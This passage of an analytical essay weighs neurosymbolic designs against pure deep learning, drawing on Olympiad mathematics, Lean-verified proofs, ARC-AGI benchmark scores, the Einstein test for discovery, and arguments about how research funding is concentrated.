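The reply also assumes that the mind is confined to the brain, which some philosophers deny. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he relies on it as other people rely on their brains. By that standard, a model that always has an interpreter available might well be a hybrid, but so might an accountant who always carries a calculator. Marcus's conclusion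 would then be true but would not distinguish AI systems from people.

Rezaee asks where the computation that a task depends on takes place, rather than where the mind ends. If a language model writes code or calls another program to do that computation, he describes the result as "orchestration, not replacement". This is a fair description of a model that passes a table of sales figures to a forecasting program somebody else wrote. It is less convincing when the model invents the algorithm, because the interpreter then only executes it. Rezaee puts the two cases on separate levels of his scale but counts both as orchestration.

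Marcus was right that the strongest systems of 2025 combined networks with symbolic software. But o3 gives much less support to his older view that engineers have to build symbols into the part of the system that does the thinking. Its interpreter was outside the network, and OpenAI's announcement says the company used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use tools as well as how.

### Kautz's six types

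The term "neurosymbolic" covers very different designs. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types in a 2020 lecture, later published as *The Third AI Summer*. The table gives an example of each, some more recent than the lecture.

| How the parts are joined | Example |
|---|---|
| Symbols go in and symbols come out, with a network in between | a chatbot answering in text, without tools |
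| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, whose tree search consults its networks |
| A network turns raw data into symbols for a symbolic program to reason about | a network that reads photographs for a rule engine |
| A symbolic program produces a network's training data | the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations |
| Rules determine the network's structure | *Neural Logic Machines* |
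| A network calls a symbolic program while it reasons | a language model that runs Python |

Every chatbot belongs in the top row because words are symbols, but if that were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, there would be no dispute. AlphaGo and a language model that runs Python are closer to the real disagreement. In AlphaGo, the hand-written search controls the system, whereas in the language model, the network is in control and can work without the program. Both are hybrids in Kautz's sense, but someone who expects deep learning to lead to AGI can much more easily accept the language model as deep learning alone.

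### Formal systems at the 2024 Olympiad

Mathematics has the best record of how the relationship between neural networks and symbolic tools changes, because the International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems for secondary-school students every year. Each problem is worth seven points and requires a full proof, so a lucky guess earns few points.

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), combines a language model with a hand-written deduction engine. The engine derives everything it can from the given facts. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram and the engine starts again. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, has equal angles at B and C. The model suggests marking the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD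 then have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at B and C are equal.

AlphaGeometry's deduction engine solved 14 of 30 past Olympiad problems by itself, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model. The language model only proposed constructions and could not have finished a proof without the engine. It also learned from 100 million examples that the engine helped generate, so AlphaGeometry belongs in two of Kautz's rows.

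For the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind combined an improved AlphaGeometry with AlphaProof, which works in Lean. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof's network then proposed steps, Lean worked out what remained to be proved after each one, and a search procedure selected which lines to pursue. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

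### Plain language in 2025

A year later, neither OpenAI nor DeepMind used a formal language for its main entry. According to The Decoder, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It worked under the students' time limits and wrote its proofs in natural language, with no internet access, code or other tools. OpenAI ran the test itself and had three former medallists grade the answers. Google DeepMind's entry, a version of Gemini called Deep Think, also scored 35 working entirely in natural language, and the competition's coordinators graded it.

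So within a year DeepMind stopped using the proof assistant, the deduction engine and the human translators, and its score went up. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a network needs a symbolic engine for exact reasoning at this level. It isn't a controlled comparison, because the problems were different and the 2025 models were newer and probably much larger. DeepMind also gave Gemini a collection of good solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. Marcus called OpenAI's result impressive but asked how the model had been trained and what each problem had cost, and OpenAI did not say.

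### Lean as a checker

Expert graders can mark six Olympiad proofs in a reasonable time, but research proofs are harder to check. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the proofs' correctness is hard to establish without expert review. As the problems became harder, formal language came back into use, but mostly after the network had found its argument.

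OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes this order of work. In August 2026 an early version of GPT-6 Astra found arguments for ten open problems, staff used the model to turn them into manuscripts, and only then did the model translate each argument into Lean. OpenAI followed the same order in September for its announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents helped find the solution, which came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and staff passed the most useful ideas from one group to another. OpenAI doesn't report how much the agents' programs contributed.

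OpenAI announced the largest release, of 722 manuscripts, on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

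OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof. Lean catches sign errors, which a tired reader can miss. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts for problems that included faulty citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean doesn't check citations. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the ones that nobody has formalized.

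Some researchers use Lean while searching for a proof, rather than only at the end. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues had language models work on open problems by writing formal proofs, because the models' informal mathematics is too unreliable. This is closer to AlphaProof's method. Which approach is better probably depends on how serious a mistake would be and on how much of the necessary mathematics Lean's library already contains.

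### A correct Lean proof of a wrong argument

A Lean proof guarantees less about the accompanying paper than it seems to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave Astra a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 this gives −1 and p(0) is 1. They asked Astra to write the argument in Lean. Astra found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof from that. Lean accepted it, and a user who saw only the acceptance might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

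They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to some order using four further derivatives of the input. The Lean version requires five, so it proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. The theorem itself probably still holds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

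These mismatches are some evidence that the network does the reasoning. If Astra had only been transcribing, the faulty factorisation would have led to a Lean proof that failed. Astra noticed or avoided the mistake and supplied new mathematics, which Lean certified. The mismatches are a nuisance for mathematicians, though, because they have to read the paper to understand the result, and the computer has checked something else.

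### Tools during training

A model that answers without symbolic tools may still have been trained with them. Developers can use symbolic software to generate training examples, as the AlphaGeometry team did, or to decide which attempts earn a reward. The proof assistant Lean did this for AlphaProof, and answer-checking programs do it for reasoning models like DeepSeek's. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it used a proof assistant to train its 2025 Olympiad model, and DeepMind says only that it trained Deep Think partly on theorem-proving data.

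Marcus could therefore say that developers have only moved the symbolic machinery from the model's use to its training, and Kautz's classification does include a type for networks that learn from symbolic programs. But this machinery, like the symbols in a model's training text, doesn't count against deep learning on any of the three readings of "alone". Dependence on automatic checkers could still slow progress in subjects that don't have them.

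### Scores with and without tools

Companies sometimes publish results for the same model in both conditions. The figures below are their own. (AIME is a school mathematics competition.)

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | AIME 2025 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | AIME 2025 | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Humanity's Last Exam | 25.4% | 38.6% |
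| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Humanity's Last Exam | 44.4% | 51.4% |

A Python interpreter removed about six-sevenths of o3's mistakes on AIME, but o3 could solve most of the problems without it. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-5.2 without tools. On this test, at least, eight months of better training made up for the lack of an interpreter.

AIME may exaggerate how much the interpreter helps with reasoning. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with Python can sometimes try all the cases instead of finding the argument the examiners intended. On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools included web search, and looking up an obscure fact has little to do with symbolic reasoning. The interpreter therefore accounts for at most the gap on that exam, and probably much less. All four models are also older than GPT-6 Astra.

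### Symbols for people

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, expects this trend to continue. He bases this on his Compression Principle, which holds that every model of the world leaves something out and that explicit symbolic reasoning makes up for it. Early computers needed a lot of this reasoning because they could store only very simplified models. He argues that computers need less of it as their models become richer.

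Sun's main example is a road junction. A human driver can't track every vehicle, so a traffic light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green, and the driver applies a simple rule. Self-driving cars that continuously shared their positions and plans could work out directly whether it was safe to cross. The light would still be useful to a pedestrian, who can't inspect the cars' calculations, and to a city council writing traffic laws. Sun concludes that symbols will be used less for computing inside AI systems and more for communication between those systems and people, in the form of specifications, safety rules and formal guarantees.

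Sun offers an argument but no experiments, and it fits driving better than mathematics. A driver reasons about a junction because she can't see everything. In a mathematical problem no information is missing, because the answer already follows from the definitions and axioms, yet OpenAI's agents still produced about 130 billion tokens on the way to their Navier–Stokes solution. Richer knowledge of the world would not have made that work unnecessary. Sun allows that planning and inference will continue in other forms, but if those forms include written derivations full of equations, it is hard to say what Sun expects to decline.

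His prediction about communication has been more accurate. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who advise AI companies on such releases have asked for formalized proofs wherever possible. The network could produce its arguments without Lean, but people needed a reason to trust them. Even so, a Lean proof communicates poorly when few people can read it and it doesn't match the paper.

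### A test for absorption

People who expect deep learning alone to lead to artificial general intelligence often say that networks will "absorb" symbolic methods. To make this claim testable, we can say that a network has absorbed a symbolic tool for a given kind of task if the network itself determines when and how to use the tool, and if it can still do the task without the tool, but less accurately or more slowly.

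To run the test, experimenters would give the same model the same problems with and without the tool, allowing more time without it because the work is slower. They should decide in advance what counts as keeping the ability. A sensible minimum is the score of skilled people who also work without the tool, measured separately for each type of problem so that a good average can't hide a complete failure on one type. Problem size should vary too. A model that multiplies three-digit numbers reliably but makes more mistakes with 20 digits has kept the ability, whereas one that fails at both never had it. If the model is just used to having an interpreter, it would be fair to retrain it a little without one.

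| System | Does the network decide when to use the tool? | Without the tool | Absorbed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | no, the program calls the network | can't complete a proof | no |
| AlphaProof | no, every step goes through Lean | can't carry out its search | no |
| o3 with Python, on AIME | yes | 88.9% instead of 98.4% | yes |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents, with code | apparently | nobody has reported a test | unknown |

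The table omits the 2025 Olympiad models because they used no tool, but they show that a network can have the ability that AlphaProof needed Lean to exercise. A system that has learned to do what its tools do still isn't deep learning alone on the stricter readings while it uses them. But the test does establish that the system's general intelligence doesn't depend on the tools, which is most of what the calculator reply is meant to establish.

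Failing the test would support Marcus only if the task is one that people can do with pencil and paper, such as keeping a small firm's accounts or checking whether a contract contradicts itself. No meteorologist can produce a modern weather forecast without a computer, so a network that couldn't either would only be matching people. For research mathematics, OpenAI could rerun its Navier–Stokes agents without letting them execute code. If they failed, they would still have to be compared with mathematicians who had no computers, who had not solved the problem either.

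## How neural systems do on tasks unlike their training data

Even when a model solves a problem without its usual tools, it may be relying on thousands of similar problems in its training data. After training on enough worked examples of compound interest, a network will get a new calculation right even if nobody has ever used those figures before. This matters for AGI because people regularly face problems that nobody has written up. A system that depends on near matches could pass most exams and still fail at such problems.

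Keeping the questions secret only partly solves this. iXBT's *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that physicists gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. The physicists first marked several of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. Astra can't have memorised answers that nobody had published, but the problems tested the use of known methods. The models did about as well without internet access, perhaps because they had learned much of the physics literature in training.

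### A puzzle from ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark, which dates from 2019, so that each question would need a new rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and asks what the same change would do to another grid. Below is a small version of a puzzle from the public training set, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty square:

```
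Example                  Puzzle

5 0      5 0 0 0         0 4
5 5  →   5 5 0 0         4 0   →   ?
         5 0 5 0
         5 5 5 5
```

The output is twice as wide and twice as tall as the input. Perhaps the rule enlarges every square, but then the top left quarter would be solid, and it has a gap. Perhaps it repeats the whole grid four times, but the top right quarter is empty. That quarter corresponds to the empty square in the input, so the rule must be to put a copy of the grid wherever the grid has a coloured square. The answer is therefore:

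```
0 0 0 4
0 0 4 0
0 4 0 0
4 0 0 0
```

One line of Python can apply this rule, so the puzzle suits the search for short programs that Chollet favours. The puzzle is also easy for people. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition that Chollet co-founded.

The second version, released in March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or use rules that depend on context. Two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only those that at least two of them solved. Their claim that people can solve every puzzle therefore applies to people as a group, and one person working alone would probably miss some.

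The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People with no prior knowledge solved all the games, according to The Decoder. The first two versions provide examples chosen to reveal the rule, but the games come with no examples or instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

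### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Making models larger hardly raised scores on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 | o3, preview | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| May 2025 | 2 | o3, as released | 3.0% |
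| November 2025 | 2 | best competition entry | 24% |
| February 2026 | 2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| February 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| March 2026 | 3 | best model at launch | about 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |

The o3 model that OpenAI released in 2025 differed from the December preview, so harder puzzles don't explain all of the fall to 3.0%. Competition entries had to run on limited hardware, which makes the 24% score more impressive than it looks.

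The table counts against a strict scale-only view from 2023, when scaling meant more text and bigger networks. It fits better with the version OpenAI defends now, which includes reinforcement learning and inference-time compute, since the scores rose without a built-in rule engine.

A sceptic can still say that each version stayed hard only until companies had trained for it, and there is some evidence for this. In late 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The model already knew the format, even though the secret puzzles were new to it. Practice on similar games could likewise teach a model to explore before it acts, though not how a particular secret game works. People also get better at crosswords with practice, and we usually still count solving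 them as thinking. But high scores on the third version are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than they would have been at its release, when all the leading models failed. Newer models also failed for a while. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

### Two harnesses and two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI launched the model with the higher score. The difference is in what the model remembers. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it has chosen to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

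The dispute started before Astra, over GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this score understated Sol's ability. With its reasoning retained and old context condensed, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it tests every model without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes scores both with and without such settings.

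Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The technology site TNW also made this comparison, and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still an eightfold rise. TNW also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result on the Standard harness.

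But TNW's headline overstates the case. ARC Prize describes nothing in the adapter that would tell Astra how to play. Nearly the same settings had only tripled Sol's low score, so the model must account for most of the rise to 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, but that also conflicts with ARC Prize's description. Other companies' models may gain just as much from better memory. Strands Agents, a software project, gives a self-reported score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the project's own harness, against an official score of 30.16%.

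The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, but 99.9% seems closer to the truth about whether a neural network can learn an unfamiliar game, since people also keep their train of thought from one move to the next. ARC Prize partly disagrees, because it thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI on the basis of either score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the third version, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI. The games are small, each has a definite goal, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect, none of which is true of running a school.

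### Program search or neural reasoning

In the scored runs, Astra had to reason in text. To plan a series of moves in a game with coloured sliding parts, it wrote in its notes `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It invented this shorthand while playing and used similar codes for positions, controls and turns. ARC Prize calls the results compact symbolic world models and says other models do something similar with less precision.

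Marcus could take this as evidence that reasoning about new situations needs symbols. But the network made up the symbols and applied the rules itself, so the runs count as deep learning even on the all-neural reading. (It had certainly seen plenty of algebra and computer code in training.)

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run programs. For the maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then added code to fight guards, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This is much closer to program synthesis. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no code interpreter.

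Smaller entries have used a mixture of methods. ARC Prize gave first place among the 2025 papers to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a network that repeatedly revises its answer. It has about 7 million weights, one ten-thousandth as many as Chinchilla, and scored around 45% on the first version and 8% on the second. The runner-up, SOAR, was a program search in which a language model wrote candidate programs and learned from its attempts. It reached 52% on the first version without hand-made building blocks. Adding components hasn't always helped, and one of the leading open entries on the third version scored best with all of its additions switched off (ARC Prize, 2026).

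The best results therefore came from neural reasoning, and program search was competitive mainly among small systems. The two are also hard to separate. Someone who guesses a rule, checks it against the example and tries another when it doesn't fit is searching for a short program in her head. Chollet suggested in December 2024 that o3 did roughly this in its chain of thought. If he was right, these puzzles do require program search, as he had argued, but a network could learn to search without anyone building the search in.

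### How Chollet changed his mind

In 2024 Chollet regarded language models as a dead end for AGI. He told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing money and attention away from other methods, as quoted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. When o3 passed 75% that December, he called it "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and accepted that it could adapt to tasks it had not seen, but said it wasn't AGI.

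He still distinguishes between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a model that reasons before it answers. In his view, base models retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and those available in March 2026 still did badly on the first version of ARC-AGI. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" is not a clear counterexample, because OpenAI had trained Astra well beyond text prediction, and even at that setting it could write notes as it played.

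Chollet also proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering benchmarks for open-ended innovation and for AI systems that improve themselves. These would be useful, but ordinary people would not find them easy. If ARC Prize cannot find simpler tasks that the best models fail, Chollet's test will be nearly met, at least for tasks that can be done on a screen.

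### How much experience people and networks need

Before launching the third version, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. It expected AI systems to need many more. In the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the median on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. Each median excludes people who failed the level, so the standard was probably a little higher than an average player's performance.

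Astra cost much more than the participants, who cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, which is at least $139 per game, since the test set has fewer than 135 games.

Counting actions also leaves out experience gained before the game began. The human players had spent decades handling objects and learning other games. Large language models train on at least 10,000 times as many words as a person hears while learning to speak. By this measure, networks still need far more experience than people, and Astra shows that a network can learn a new game quickly once it has had that experience.

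*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that Mithil Vakde trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, the network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. That is a remarkable result for the price, but people do about twice as well on ARC-AGI-1 without any practice puzzles. The comparison is unfair to the network, because people start out knowing far more than 1,000 puzzles. Still, it suggests that the missing half of the score comes from general knowledge of the world, which current networks get from enormous amounts of data. Needing so much data is a serious handicap in fields where little exists. It matters less for office work, where a company can pay for the training once and sell the result to everyone.

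### Research without an answer key

Unlike players of a game, who can tell when they have won, researchers often have to decide what would count as a good answer. According to iXBT, models are still better at solving problems with checkable answers than at choosing an important problem, asking the right question or knowing when to change direction. This is iXBT's judgement and was not measured, because the 50 physics problems had already been chosen for the models.

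One attempt at more open-ended research with Astra has been hard to judge. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of quantum gravity, having used about 400 million tokens from the model. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman praised the perseverance involved, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called the proposal a "publicity stunt". A person directed the work, so even a correct theory wouldn't show what Astra could do alone.

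A more modest example in the same article is more convincing. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. The model named a French aristocrat and found a travel journal of his, cited in a 2014 dissertation. Humphries confirmed the match from the handwriting. Nobody had identified the sketchbook's maker before, but the model did so by connecting evidence that was already in the archives.

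### Hassabis's Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test of novelty. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which a system must independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Elon Musk objected that such a feat would show superintelligence, as NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports. He has a point, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed. Passing would be very strong evidence of general intelligence, but by most definitions a system could have general intelligence and still fail.

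Researchers have started to build the models this test requires. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on text up to 1913. Much of the difficulty is keeping later knowledge out. Its developers questioned it about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If its answers show knowledge of an event after 1913, modern text has probably got into its training data.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, also found modern knowledge in a larger model, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They used Claude models to train it to hold a conversation, which added more modern influence. Relativity was already in its training text, so they tested instead whether it could learn to program from a few examples in Python. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved some, all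 with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best-known success, it saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests it had some idea of an inverse operation, but inventing a theory would require far more.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model with 110 million weights, trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, could arrive at the Sun-centred view. The model sometimes wrote sentences about a moving Earth but couldn't give a coherent explanation, and the researchers don't claim that it reasoned its way towards the Sun-centred view. A model that small struggles to sustain any argument, so the experiment had little chance of succeeding.

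Researchers can test for discovery without a historical model by disguising a known idea. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turned famous ideas into puzzles without the usual technical terms and asked current models to solve them. But a model may still recognise the idea. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured this by asking an open OpenAI model with 20 billion weights which of two accounts reinterpreted an existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, about chance, with disguised names. The exception was relativity, which it got right every time even in disguise, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable to anyone who knows physics, whatever letters are used. The model was fairly small and only had to recognise a new idea, not produce one, but the test shows how easily recall can be mistaken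 for insight.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the kind of reasoning Einstein used. The Decoder summarises his argument in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Networks learn from errors in their predictions, and in 1911 Newton's theory made almost no errors. The known exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by proposing an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks a system trained to reduce error would have done the same. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks Einstein could invent them only by imagining the physical experience of a person in free fall, who no longer feels any weight.

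Zahavy is right about the data, but prediction error wasn't the only clue. Newton's gravity acts instantly over any distance, while Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A model could find that contradiction by reasoning from the two theories, without new measurements. It is unclear whether it would then come up with the falling man thought experiment.

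The Einstein test is also limited by the amount of text available. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave less. At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to weights, a trillion tokens suits a network of about 50 billion weights, smaller than Chinchilla itself. If such a model failed to discover general relativity, the cause might be its size or its limited training rather than anything missing from neural networks in general.

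## Whether the larger research effort will decide the outcome

Supporters of rival methods can argue that their results are weak because these methods have had far less money and far fewer chips and researchers than deep learning in recent years. But that shortage is also a reason to bet against them. Deep learning could reach AGI first even if another method needed less work to get there, because so many more people are working on deep learning.

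### DeepMind's argument for the paradigm's lead

Shah and colleagues make this argument in DeepMind's 2025 safety plan. They had a practical reason to make it, since many of their precautions would not apply if developers switched to a completely different kind of AI. They give three reasons to doubt that developers will switch soon.

One is the paradigm's head start in money and skills. Developers had multiplied the computation in the largest training runs by about four every year for 14 years, and the cost of training the leading systems by 2.4 every year from 2016 to 2024. They designed their data centres for deep learning, so a different method would get less out of them. Universities and companies have also trained people in the skills that deep learning needs. In 2023 AI courses on the teaching website Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments. (Enrolments measure interest better than they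 measure research ability, but the direction is clear.)

Another reason is that a method's success weakens the incentive to fund its rivals. An unproven method is riskier than an improvement to a proven one and takes longer to produce returns. If it worked, it could also make existing data centres and skills less valuable. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews economic models that support this point. In one of them, by Daron Acemoglu, researchers keep improving the leading technology even when society would benefit from maintaining an alternative, because whoever maintains it pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit.

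The last reason is that Shah and colleagues know of no rival, mature or not, that comes close to matching the current paradigm. They admit that this isn't decisive, since science has had many unexpected paradigm changes.

These reasons support each other, so they are weaker as separate pieces of evidence. A method that nobody funds will stay immature, so deep learning lacks a mature rival partly because of where the money went. The point about incentives also holds only while deep learning keeps improving. If progress stopped for three years, investors who had ignored the alternatives would have a good reason to look at them. The argument therefore shows that few people will look elsewhere until present methods disappoint them, but it is little help in judging whether those methods can reach AGI.

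Shah and colleagues also needed only a fairly short forecast. Their evidence of continued progress covers the five years to 2030, which is long enough for a safety plan they expect to revise. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s would need the paradigm's lead to last much longer.

### Rising costs as a reason to look elsewhere

Shah and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. If each generation of models costs much more than the one before, a cheaper method becomes more valuable.

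In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) cited an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3 and already considered such costs painful. If the cost of training a leading model had grown 2.4-fold each year since then, it would have reached about $2.3 billion by 2026. A research project with a one in ten chance of halving that cost would have had an expected saving of $600,000 on one training run in 2020, and would have one of about $115 million in 2026. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million. On these figures, no company could have justified designing a chip for such a project in 2020, but one might now, even if chip development has become more expensive.

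Shah and colleagues still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment. They are probably right, because a company can also cut costs by improving its neural networks. Genewein and colleagues give the example of sparse mixture-of-experts models, which save a lot of computation by using only some parts of the network for each token. Rising costs should therefore widen the search for new methods, but mostly among different kinds of neural network.

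### Counting papers

The imbalance is smaller in publications than in spending. In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières searched a large database of scientific publications for terms typical of each tradition, such as "expert system" and "Prolog" on the symbolic side and "perceptron" and "deep learning" on the neural side. In February 2018 they found 65,522 symbolic publications and 106,278 neural ones, or about 1.6 neural for every symbolic one. These totals include decades of older work, so they are a poor measure of what researchers were doing in 2018. The categories also overlap. "Tree search" counts as a symbolic term, so DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, whose title includes both "deep neural networks" and "tree search", fits both lists.

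Klinger and colleagues tracked the direction of research using preprints that scientists had posted online up to August 2020. AI papers made up 20% of preprints posted in the first half of that year, and 94% of the AI papers dated from after 2012. Software sorted the papers into topics by finding words that tended to occur together. The share of topics associated with symbolic methods fell, while the shares for computer vision and language grew.

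They then measured how diverse the research was. One of their measures squares each topic's share and adds up the results. Four topics with 25% each give a total of 0.25, while one topic with 85% and three with 5% each give 0.73, so a higher total means less diversity. Other measures also accounted for how different the topics were from each other. On most of them, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. So the deep learning boom seems to have broadened AI research at first, and the evidence for a later narrowing is weak.

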